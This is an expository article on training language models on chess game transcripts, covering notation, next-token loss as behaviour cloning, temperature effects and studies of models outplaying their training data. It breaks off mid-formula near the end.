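# Next-token training on game transcripts: a learned policy or an imitation of the text

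## Game records as training text, and what the question asks

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Most such models train on ordinary prose, but since about 2020 researchers have also trained them on the written records of board games, mainly chess, and then had them play. The model receives the moves so far as text, and the next move it writes is the one it plays. Such models often produce legal and sensible moves without a board or a rule book. The dispute is over whether they have learned a rule for choosing moves that carries over to new positions, or only the regularities of text that looks like a chess record.

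The training text looks like this game from 1979, which is a sample in the programming library python-chess. The comment in braces was added for illustration.

```
[Event "?"]
[Site "?"]
[Date "1979.??.??"]
[Round "?"]
[White "Molinari"]
[Black "Bordais"]
[Result "0-1"]

1. e4 c5 2. c4 Nc6 3. Ne2 Nf6 4. Nbc3 Nb4
5. g3 {White overlooks the threat.} 5... Nd3# 0-1
```

This is PGN, Portable Game Notation. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (rec.games.chess, 1994) requires these seven headers for archived games, and many files add others, such as the players' ratings. Each move consists of a piece letter and a destination square, though pawns have no letter. "Nc6" is a knight to c6, "c4" is a pawn to c4, and "#" marks checkmate. The departure square is left out unless the reader needs it, so the way a move is written can depend on where the other pieces stand.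 White's fourth move is "Nbc3", with an extra b, because both white knights could reach c3.

Meyer-Kahlen, in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, describes a barer notation, which chess programs use to exchange moves. The same game in UCI is a string of departure and arrival squares:

```
e2e4 c7c5 c2c4 b8c6 g1e2 g8f6 b1c3 c6b4 g2g3 b4d3
```

There are no piece names here, and no sign for a capture or for mate. Neither notation contains the board. For that there is FEN, which describes a single position in one line. Just before Black's last move the position was:

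```
r1bqkb1r/pp1ppppp/5n2/2p5/1nP1P3/2N3P1/PP1PNP1P/R1BQKB1R b KQkq - 0 5
```

The line describes the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, the square for an en passant capture (none here), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

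### From text to policy

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its designers decide how to divide the text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) makes every square one token, so e2e4 becomes "e2, e4". *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes each character of PGN a token, so "Nc6" takes three. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four tokens for each move: the piece, its departure square, its arrival square and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. These choices affect how hard the task is. A model given only squares has to work out from earlier moves that the piece on b4 is a knight, whereas the four-token scheme includes the piece in every move.

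Next-token training (also causal language modelling) works in the same way under all these schemes. Write a game as tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. For each place in the sequence the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as possible over the whole collection of games. If the model gives the move that comes next a probability of 0.02, that move adds about 3.9 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Nothing in the formula refers to winning, or to legality. White's 5. g3 allows mate in one, and training on this game raises the probability of that blunder by the same mechanism as it raises the probability of Black's mating reply.

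A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each state of a game. In the FEN position above, a policy might put 0.7 on the knight move to d3 and divide the remaining 0.3 among Black's other moves. A token model computes a move's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. With squares as tokens, the probability of b4d3 after a history h is p(b4 | h) × p(d3 | h, b4). Since any valid sequence of moves leads to exactly one position, Shen and colleagues describe next-token training on human games as training an "autoregressive policy", which produces each token from the tokens before it.

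In this formal sense, though, every such network gives a distribution over continuations, even before training. The question is meaningful only for a usable policy, one that picks legal and good moves in states that are new to the model, including those its own play leads to.

Behaviour cloning, the older way to get a policy from game records, is supervised learning on state-action pairs. The learner receives a position and the move a player chose there, and training raises the probability of that move. The Maia chess bots, for example, are networks cloned from the play of people within narrow rating bands. Their training pairs come from ordinary PGN files, which software replays to reconstruct the position before each move.

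Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) claimed in *ChessGPT* that imitation learning and language modelling coincide for chess. They trained a language model on both game records and chess writing. They pointed out that policy data from robots or video games are not text, whereas chess states and moves can both be written as text. "We can directly treat chess as a text game", they wrote, so the objective of imitation learning falls under causal language modelling over the game records.

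The argument is correct about the objective, but the data differ. A behaviour-cloning dataset pairs each action with a state, whereas a bare game transcript lists only the actions, and a reader has to compute the state from them. The training loss also covers the opponent's moves, and often headers and comments, which are not the player's choices of action. So next-token training on transcripts amounts to behaviour cloning of a chess player only to the extent that the network recovers the position, or something that serves the same purpose, from the list of moves, and whether it does is an empirical question.

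### How researchers score play

An engine is a chess program that searches through possible continuations and returns a move with a score. In Meyer-Kahlen's sample session, the engine receives the position after 1. e4 e5, reports scores of 13 to 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) as its search deepens, and returns the move g1f3. Researchers commonly use the engine Stockfish as an opponent for their models and to evaluate single moves.

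Moves are judged by centipawn loss, the difference between the engine's score for its preferred move and its score for the move played. If the best move keeps a position at +50 and the player's move leaves it at −20, the loss is 70 centipawns. *Frequently Asked Questions* from Lichess, the free chess server whose games supply much of the field's training data, treats a low average loss over a game as a sign of strong play.

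The average can mislead, however, because the same loss matters more in a level position than in one that is already winning. Lichess gives a formula, fitted to real games, that converts a score of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning: 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1). By this formula, losing 300 centipawns from a level position cuts the chance from 50 per cent to about 25, while the same loss from a score of +1000 cuts it from about 97 per cent to about 93.

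An Elo rating summarises the results of whole games. Tables from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, give a player rated 200 points above an opponent an expected score of 0.76 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. After each game, the player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 20, the favourite gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Lichess uses a related method, Glicko-2, which adds a confidence interval to each rating. It warns against comparing ratings between organisations because their pools of players differ, so a model's 1500 rating on Lichess is not equivalent to a person's 1500 rating from FIDE.

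The sampling temperature τ also affects every such measurement, because the same trained network can play quite differently at different temperatures. The model outputs a probability distribution, and a sampling procedure turns it into a move. The procedure divides the model's raw scores by τ before converting them to probabilities, which raises each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. If three moves have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1, the most likely move rises to 0.66 at τ = 0.5 and to more than 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperatures from 0.001, where play is almost deterministic, to 1.5, where unlikely moves appear more often than in the model's own distribution.

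### Three meanings of "only imitates"

The objection that a model "only imitates" its training data runs together three different possibilities.

Imitating the text may mean repeating memorised sequences. After the nine half-moves up to 5. g3, for example, the model writes Nd3 because that game was in its training data. Memorisation can be enough for the popular openings, but not for many whole games, because the number of possible games grows too fast. Zhang and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that records could cover all possible games much beyond move 15.

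It may also mean that the model follows local patterns in the text without tracking the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) call such patterns "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the sequence. Chess text has many of them. In UCI, a square where a piece has just arrived is a plausible departure square a few moves later, and a capture often brings a recapture on the same square. Enough rules of thumb like these might yield legal moves in ordinary positions, but they would fail where legality depends on the whole board, as when a knight cannot move because it shields its own king. Both this and recitation from memory are surface imitation, because the output resembles game records but does not depend on the state of the game.

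On the remaining reading, the model tracks the board and plays as the recorded players would have played. According to Toshniwal and colleagues, the model must infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces are, and choose a piece that can legally move and a legal square for it. To predict the actual move, it must also learn some strategy. In the 1979 game, after Black's knight reaches b4, such a model may still give 5. g3 a fair probability, because players of a certain strength do miss the threat.

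This last kind of imitation is itself a policy. It gives move probabilities even for positions that no one has reached before, and a poor move from it is a poor choice in a real position. The policy need not be the best play the network is capable of. In Zhang and colleagues' idealised account, the data come from k players, and player i chooses move y in situation x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the players' average, (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x), including their errors. A lower temperature, a different prompt or further training might draw better moves from the same network. The objection that the network only imitates is therefore evidence against its having a policy only if the imitation is of the surface kind.

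The three can also occur in the same model. It could reproduce memorized openings, track the board in the middlegame and rely on text patterns in rare endgames, so a result from one phase of the game may not hold in another.

### Tests that would tell them apart

The most direct test is to give the model positions that are absent from its training data and check whether its moves are legal and good. Toshniwal and colleagues measured these separately from agreement with the human player. They gave their model an unseen game prefix plus the departure square of the next move, and asked for the arrival square. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, with f1 as the departure square, five answers are legal. The answer g1 would suggest that the model failed to track that the piece on f1 is a bishop, and g2 would suggest that it failed to track the pawn there. A legal answer that differs from the human's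 move indicates neither error.

Test games can also be more or less novel. Li and colleagues trained a model on the disc-flipping game Othello, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, and then tested it on games that began with that move. A model can't succeed on this test by reciting whole games, but it might succeed by using local patterns that carry over to the missing games. Testing it on kinds of positions that never appear in the training data would make this harder.

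A second test is to compare different move orders that reach the same position. The moves 1. c4 c5 2. Nc3 Nc6 3. e4 Nf6 4. Nge2 Nb4 5. g3 lead to exactly the FEN line given earlier. Black's moves are the same as in the 1979 game, but White's first four come in a different order, which changes the notation for the knight moves from "Nbc3" to "Nc3" and from "Ne2" to "Nge2". A policy that depends on the position should respond to both records alike, but a model that relies on text patterns may not.

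Small differences are harder to interpret. History matters under the rules in one way, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Earlier moves are also evidence of how strong the players are, which is useful to a model that imitates people even when the history makes no difference under the rules. A shift in preference between two reasonable moves is therefore weak evidence against board tracking. It would be stronger evidence if a legal move got a high probability after one history and almost none after the other.

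Researchers can also examine the network's internal activations by training a board-state probe, a small classifier that predicts the position of the pieces from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output was a board with a single disc altered, then checked whether the predicted moves became those that are legal on the altered board. A similar test in chess would erase the knight on b4 from the model's internal representation of the board and check whether b4d3 disappears from the likely moves.

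A model's ability to recover from its own errors matters because it has to continue from the positions they create. In Zhang and colleagues' matches, the program appended each of the model's moves and each Stockfish reply to the PGN text and fed the result back. A weak move therefore becomes part of the next prompt and can lead the game away from anything in the records, a problem called error accumulation in the behaviour cloning literature. The legality and centipawn loss of the model's moves after an error measure its recovery, whereas its accuracy on other people's games does not.

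If a model also writes explanations, we can check whether its stated reasons agree with its moves. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, call reasoning unfaithful when it is inconsistent with the chosen move, as when the text announces mate on d3 but the move retreats the knight to c6. Such a mismatch shows that the stated reasoning did not determine the move. A match is weaker evidence, since a model could pick its move first and then write an explanation to fit.

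## What the training objective implies in theory

### The token loss as a behaviour-cloning loss

Take a transcript that contains nothing but moves, a₁, …, a_N, and write hₙ for the moves that come before the nth. If move aₙ consists of the tokens y₁, …, yₖ, it adds to the next-token loss

− log p(y₁ | hₙ) − log p(y₂ | hₙ, y₁) − … − log p(yₖ | hₙ, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Since a move's probability π(aₙ | hₙ) is the product of its token probabilities, these terms add up to − log π(aₙ | hₙ), and the whole game gives

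L = − Σₙ log π(aₙ | hₙ).

Behaviour cloning minimises exactly this quantity when the learner's state is the history hₙ and the recorded action is aₙ. If a model gives the departure square b4 a probability of 0.5 and then the arrival square d3 a probability of 0.8, the two tokens add 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss. The whole move has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives the same total loss, about 0.92.

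*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the actions are tokens, and each action simply appends the chosen token to the text. Next-token training is then a special case of behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) contains the same reduction, which is exact and applies to any text, including chess transcripts.

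The state in this equivalence is the list of moves, not the board. Two move orders that lead to the same position therefore count as different states, and no term in the loss penalizes the model for making different predictions in each.

Rohatgi and colleagues also restate a guarantee for the favourable case, in which some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source of the data exactly. After training on n games, the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole games and the true one is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of different models the architecture can express. If each whole game is given a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is lower than the source's by at most the unsquared Hellinger distance. For example, let a game score 1 if it contains no illegal moves and 0 otherwise. All the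 recorded games score 1, so a model at distance 0.05 that plays both sides would produce entirely legal games at least 95 per cent of the time, however long the games are.

For real networks, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters, and their source data held about a billion games. If each parameter takes 16 bits, log |Π| is about 555 million and the bound on the distance is slightly above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Trained networks often do far better than this bound, but counting the possible models does not explain why. The guarantee also covers only games in which the model supplies both sides' moves, so an opponent with unusual habits can lead the model into positions the guarantee doesn't cover. And if no parameter setting fits the data source, the error can compound over the length of the game, as it can in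 robot imitation.

### A policy over legal moves

A token model can give some probability to strings that are not legal moves. To compare policies, Shen and colleagues therefore take the product of a move's token probabilities as its raw score, π̃(a | s), and rescale it over the legal moves:

π(a | s) = π̃(a | s) / Σ π̃(a′ | s), with the sum over all legal moves a′ in s.

Suppose that in the 1979 game, after 5. g3, the mating move has a raw score of 0.56, Black's other legal moves have a total of 0.24, and illegal strings have the remaining 0.20. The rescaled policy gives the mating move 0.56/0.80 = 0.70 and the other legal moves a total of 0.30.

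The rescaling uses knowledge from outside the model, because a chess program has to supply the list of legal moves. A model that put nine tenths of its probability on illegal strings would still have a legal policy after rescaling. The formula measures which legal moves a model prefers, but the sum in the denominator is a better measure of whether the model has learned the rules.

Picking the most likely token at each step can also miss the most likely move. Suppose a model gives the departure square f6 a probability of 0.40, split equally between the arrival squares e4 and g4, and gives b4 a probability of 0.35, nine tenths of which goes to d3. Choosing token by token produces f6e4 or f6g4, each with a probability of 0.20, although b4d3 has a probability of 0.315. A model's apparent strength can therefore depend on whether researchers choose the most likely token at each step or the most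 likely whole move.

The loss also covers the opponent's moves, so the network learns a policy for each side, with the loser's moves counting as much as the winner's, and it can play out a game by itself. Shen and colleagues used this ability in a later training stage, sampling continuations from a pretrained model and assembling them into reasoning traces. In that stage they also removed the opponent's moves from the loss, since the environment supplies them at test time. A model of the opponent's likely replies is useful for looking ahead, but the objective does not reward choosing the move that does best against those replies.

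### The ideal predictor as a mixture of players

Suppose the games come from several types of player, and type i plays move a after history h with probability fᵢ(a | h). The prediction that minimises the loss is

π(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) fᵢ(a | h),

where P(i | h) is the probability that the player to move is of type i, given the game so far. By Bayes' rule this weight is proportional to the type's share of the data multiplied by the probability that such a player would have made the earlier moves.

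Zhang and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each player in the data has a fixed, equal weight. They prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot then outscore the best of those players, because the average reward of a mixture is the average of the players' rewards. Lowering the temperature removes this limit by turning the average into something like a majority vote. They note that unequal weights might also remove it, but leave that analysis to future work.

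A small example suggests that a model trained to imitate several players can outperform each of them. Suppose two specialists each find the right move 90 per cent of the time in their own opening and 50 per cent of the time in the other's, and nine tenths of the recorded games in each opening come from its specialist. A model that reproduces this mixture finds the right move in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of positions in either opening. Each specialist, facing both openings equally often, averages 70 per cent.

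The weights also make the model's predictions depend on how well the player has done so far. Let weak and strong players be equally common. Weak players blunder on 20 per cent of moves and find the best move on 40 per cent; strong players blunder on 2 per cent and find the best move on 80 per cent. Before any evidence, the model should predict the best move with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. After one blunder the chance that the player is weak is

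(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 10/11,

and the predicted rate of best moves falls to (10/11) × 0.4 + (1/11) × 0.8, or about 44 per cent. Since a best move only doubles the odds in favour of a strong player, it takes more than three of them to make up for the blunder.

This is correct prediction, and networks trained on human games seem to exploit it. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the network Maia-3 predicts human moves more accurately when it receives earlier positions as well as the current one. The gain is greatest for weaker players, probably because the history carries information about who is playing. A related network, Maia-2, takes the player's skill level as an explicit input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's predicted move changes from a blunder at the lowest skill setting to the engine's best move at higher ones. The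 positions were selected for this pattern, so the count does not measure how common it is, but it does show that one set of weights can hold both a weak player's policy and a strong one's.

### When the model's own moves become evidence

When the model plays a game, half of the moves in the history are its own. If it samples a blunder, the weights shift towards weak players as they would after a human opponent's blunder, even though there is no weak player to infer. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

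In a simple example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on the location, learns that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

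The error lies in one factor of the update. For a hidden factor θ, an action a and an observation o, ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle term is legitimate evidence when somebody who knew θ chose the action. If the model chose it without knowing θ, the term has to go, which leaves

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Their model imitated an expert who usually picks the best arm. Under ordinary conditioning, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, because each pull made that arm look like the expert's favourite. Under the corrected rule, it found the best arm in all three runs.

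How much this harms play in chess is less clear than the slot machine example suggests. The moves determine the board, so the model's own moves can't mislead it about the position in this way. In the example with weak and strong players, sampling from the exact mixture does not lower the average quality of play. The best-move rate falls to 44 per cent after a blunder and rises to 67 per cent after a best move, but averaged over the model's possible first moves it is still 60 per cent. The model's games divide into weak and strong ones, as the recorded games do.

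The harm comes when a blunder has a cause other than the mixture of players. A network may misread an unusual position and go wrong more often than either type of player would. It then attributes the mistake to a weak player, and its next move gets worse with nothing to offset the loss. The calculation behind a move is also hidden from the model. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a stock trader with private information. The trader's purchases always precede a profit, so a model of the trader expects to profit from any purchase it makes itself. A piece sacrifice could work the same way in chess. Strong players usually give up a piece after working out that they can win it back, and a model that copies the sacrifice without the calculation may play on as if it could too.

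Ortega and colleagues propose a change in training called counterfactual teaching. At each turn the model plays a move sampled from its own distribution. An expert who knows the hidden factor then names the move they would have made, and the loss is the negative log probability the model gave that move. The game continues from the model's move. Recorded games cannot supply the expert's responses, because once the model departs from a record, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another game that begins with the same moves may come from a different kind of player. More data does not help, and Ortega and colleagues leave learning from records alone as an open problem.

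They also expect the effect to be negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden factor. In PGN, rating headers largely reveal the player's strength. If the header makes it 99 per cent certain that the player is strong, one blunder lowers the predicted best-move rate only from about 80 per cent to 76.

The Result header causes a different problem. It comes before the moves, so a user can ask for a game that White wins. Douglas and colleagues analyse such requests with a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and everything else loses. When players pick at random, two thirds of the wins begin with a heart, so a model trained on their games and conditioned on winning also begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it began with a diamond.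 The model chooses its first move as if a weaker player would make the later ones. In chess, it would tend to avoid lines that win only with several accurate moves in a row.

The fault comes from the structure of the data, so a larger model has it too. Douglas and colleagues reduced it by retraining a model on its own games. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. Its average score when moving first was 0.71, and two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83.

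Language models also perform worse outside chess when their context contains mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the earlier answers. They scored each update separately, so a wrong earlier total did not by itself make later answers wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found drops of 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding when the context contained mistakes, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of that drop comes from models copying the earlier answer, so it is weaker evidence that they infer a skill level from the context.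 Sinha and colleagues also found that deleting the history reduced the problem. The chess equivalent would be to give the model only the current position.

### Illegal moves and bad moves

In the position after 5. g3, the move b4a2 is legal but gives up a knight for a pawn, while b4b5 is illegal for a knight. Players who see the mate choose neither. If neither move appears in the data, the loss pushes both probabilities towards zero in the same way. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) conclude in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the objective does not allow a model to tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones. They tried two changes that do separate the two kinds of move. One was to train on random legal games, in which absurd moves occur as often as good ones. The other was to replace the recorded move with a target that spreads probability equally over the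 legal moves. Both changes remove the information about which moves are good.

The ordinary loss still favours legal moves. A model that puts 5 per cent of its probability on illegal moves would lower its loss by about 0.05 per move by shifting that share to legal ones. This effect is strong for rules that matter constantly but almost nil for rules that rarely matter. If a situation arises once in ten thousand moves, the same correction lowers the average loss by about 0.000005.

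Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence that can continue. Whether a model is sound therefore depends on how it picks moves. A model that always takes its most probable move can be sound even if it gives illegal moves some probability. Sampling at temperature 1 rules out soundness, because the standard output layer gives every token a probability above zero.

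*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from Mark Gold's 1967 negative result about learning from examples alone. An adversary picks a language, meaning any set of strings, from a known list and reveals its members one by one, without saying which strings lie outside it. The learner must eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for the simple languages that finite automata generate.

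An example with sets of integers shows why. The possible answers are the set of all integers and, for each s, the set of integers from −s upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", then adds −1 and continues until the guess is "from −1 upwards", and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses, because otherwise it would fail when that set was the true answer. It therefore keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the true answer, which in this case is the set of all integers.

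Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the task becomes possible for every countable list of languages if the learner only has to produce new valid strings, not identify the language. They extended the result to prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string, much as a chess opponent does. Their method can lose breadth because it may draw on an ever narrower part of the language. Similarly, a player who moves a knight out and back whenever the rules allow it plays legal chess but has no usable policy.

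From these theorems Balogh and Jelasity infer that a model matching the rules exactly is impossible to learn from samples, and that a sound one is at least possible in theory. Both inferences are weak for chess. The positive theorem assumes infinite languages, and Gold's impossibility result needs infinitely many candidate languages. Neither condition holds here, because Balogh and Jelasity capped their training games at 150 moves. The number of candidate rule sets is therefore enormous but finite, and a learner can identify the right one from any finite collection in the limit, though this may take far more data than any dataset contains. The possibility proof also relies on an algorithm that can check whether a string belongs to each candidate language, which is very different from training a network.

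One point from the theorems does carry over, namely that legal games never contradict a rule that is too permissive. If a player believed that the king may castle through an attacked square, no recorded game would prove them wrong. The missing evidence comes from frequencies, which the loss uses but the theorems ignore. If such castling were legal, somebody in millions of games would have done it.

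### Whether form is enough

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) raise the more philosophical objection that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...", however much text it sees. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it. Because that intent concerns something outside language, they argue, text contains only half of the relation. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages. It can pass for one of the islanders in small talk, but when the other describes a home-made catapult or asks for help against a bear, it has no idea what the words refer to.

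Bender and Koller's Java example is closer to chess. In it, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to execute a program. They argue that this test is unfair because the code does not contain the information needed to run it. A chess transcript is like such a program, with the board position as its output. By analogy, a model trained only on moves should be unable to work out the position.

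The analogy fails because each move in a transcript depends on the board that the earlier moves produced. A move from b4 to d3, for example, is evidence of what stood on b4. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, in which the Java code includes unit tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. They accept that a system might then learn meaning, but only if its designers have equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. A chess model doesn't need this, because training it to predict the next move already rewards it for keeping track of the pieces.

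Bender and Koller could answer that the board is not meaning in their sense. They allow that a learner might recover "deep syntax", the hidden structure of sentences, from form alone, and a chess position could count as such structure. In that case, their thesis is compatible with a model that tracks the board and plays well, and it does not support the view that transcript models only imitate the surface of the text. If the board does count as meaning, their thesis implies that models cannot recover it, which experiments can test.

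Their argument still applies to things the moves leave open. A list of squares doesn't establish that a1 is a corner on White's side of a physical board, since a mirrored layout with the same labels would fit every game equally well. This doesn't matter for play, because writing "b4d3" is the move, and the token doesn't have to refer to anything else to work. But a comment such as "White overlooks the threat" is a statement about the game and about a person's oversight, and a model can place it plausibly without having connected it to either.

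## How well models trained only on moves play

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) were among the first to try to get chess play from text alone. They took GPT-2, a general language model with 774 million parameters, and continued its training on 2.8 million games in PGN. The resulting model wrote convincing game records that reproduced named openings and were about as long as real ones. The player with the higher rating in the header won 70.9 per cent of these games. But about 10 per cent of the model's moves were illegal, and a chess library had to filter them out before people could play against it.

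One sample game from Noever and colleagues' model follows the Najdorf Sicilian, a standard opening, legally for eight moves. On move 9 a white rook captures on e6, a square that neither white rook can reach. On move 18 a white pawn on the a-file captures on the same file, although pawns capture only diagonally. Both moves are illegal, but the notation still looks like chess, and Noever and colleagues asked whether a much simpler statistical model could have convinced a casual observer just as well. They noticed that the model played well early in the game and worse later, as would be expected if it had memorised openings, but they did not measure its strength.

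### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained separate networks on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The training text contained the moves and the result but no ratings. During play, no program restricted the output to legal moves, and a model lost the game if five samples in a row failed to give one.

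Each model played 100 games against each of Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5, with Stockfish given 100 milliseconds per move. Zhang and colleagues had first estimated the levels' Lichess ratings by having them play several hundred games against Maia bots on the site. The ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap. Zhang and colleagues put the 1000 model at roughly 1450. Under the Elo formula, that 450-point lead gives it an expected score of about 0.93 per game against a player rated 1000. The researchers use the term "transcendence" for a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the players who produced its data.

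To find out where the gain comes from, they took 100 games that the 1000 model played at temperature 0.001. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1. Stockfish gave the model an average winning chance of 39.95 per cent after the moves it played and 37.80 per cent after the alternatives. The gain was small in most positions and large in a few. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

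### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang and colleagues' first proposition is the limit from the previous section, that an equal mixture of players sampled at temperature 1 cannot outscore the best of them. The other three concern lower temperatures. The second is that sampling beats the best player at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always playing the most probable move does. This is because the model always plays that move when the temperature is near zero.

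The third proposition is about a single noisy player, who picks a move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best one. With m possible moves, the player chooses the best with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/m and each of the others with probability ρ/m. Even a player who picks at random 90 per cent of the time from 30 moves plays the best move with probability 0.13 and each other move with probability 0.03. A model of this player, sampled at a low enough temperature, plays almost perfectly, even though nearly all its training games were terrible.

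In the fourth case, each of k players is perfect in one part of the game and plays at random elsewhere. With five players and 30 legal moves per position, the best move has a probability of about 0.23, with 0.20 coming from the specialist and about 0.03 from the other players' random choices. Each wrong move has a probability of less than 0.03, so the most probable move is again the best one in every position.

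The majority vote that low temperature produces combines the players' probabilities for each move rather than counting their first choices. If one player plays a rook move with probability 0.6 and a bishop move with probability 0.4, and another plays a pawn move with probability 0.6 and the same bishop move with probability 0.4, the average is 0.4 for the bishop move and 0.3 for each of the others. The model then plays the bishop move, which is neither player's first choice.

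Whether the vote helps depends on how the players go wrong. Take a position with seven plausible moves, and suppose every player finds the best one 40 per cent of the time and scatters the other 60 per cent evenly over the remaining six. Each wrong move then has 10 per cent. At temperature 1 the model finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, like the players. At temperature 0.5 the rate is

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) ≈ 73 per cent,

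and near zero it is 100 per cent.

If 45 per cent of the players' choices instead fall on one tempting error, such as a capture that loses the queen two moves later, the players still choose the best move 40 per cent of the time. The other five moves share the remaining 15 per cent. The model plays the best move 44 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 24 per cent of the time at 0.1, and near zero it plays the error every time.

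Real players seem to share many of their errors. If their mistakes were scattered as in the first example, the 1000 model at temperature 0.001 would nearly always play Stockfish's first choice. It did so 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent at temperature 1. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because several moves are often about equally good, and some may come from the network's own mistakes. Still, lowering the temperature removed only a small part of the players' error.

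Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with noise added, whereas a 1000-rated player does play like a noisy 1500. As evidence, they measured how varied players' moves were in common positions and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose. They used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middlegame, and compared only three datasets.

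*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides some evidence against the rival explanation that networks of this size cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever their data. Badanin tested the 1500 model and a network by Karvonen, which is the same size but was trained on a different selection of games. Both played Stockfish under identical conditions, with illegal moves filtered out. The 1500 model reached a rating of 1733 and Karvonen's reached 1873. These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, so 1733 does not mean that the model passed its Lichess cap.

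### Other routes past the data

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the vote requires many players to have faced the same position. Most middlegame positions after move 16 occur only once in their data, so each has one recorded move and no others to average it with. If a network still removes noise there, it must be combining evidence from different positions that it treats as similar.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. "Skill denoising" is the vote just described, and it requires the sources' errors to be independent. "Skill selection" means relying on whichever source is good at the task. "Skill generalization" means combining what different sources know to answer questions that no source could answer.

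The two opening specialists in the previous section, whose mixture found the right move more often than either of them, are a case of selection. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can work only if the average over test inputs x of

(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))

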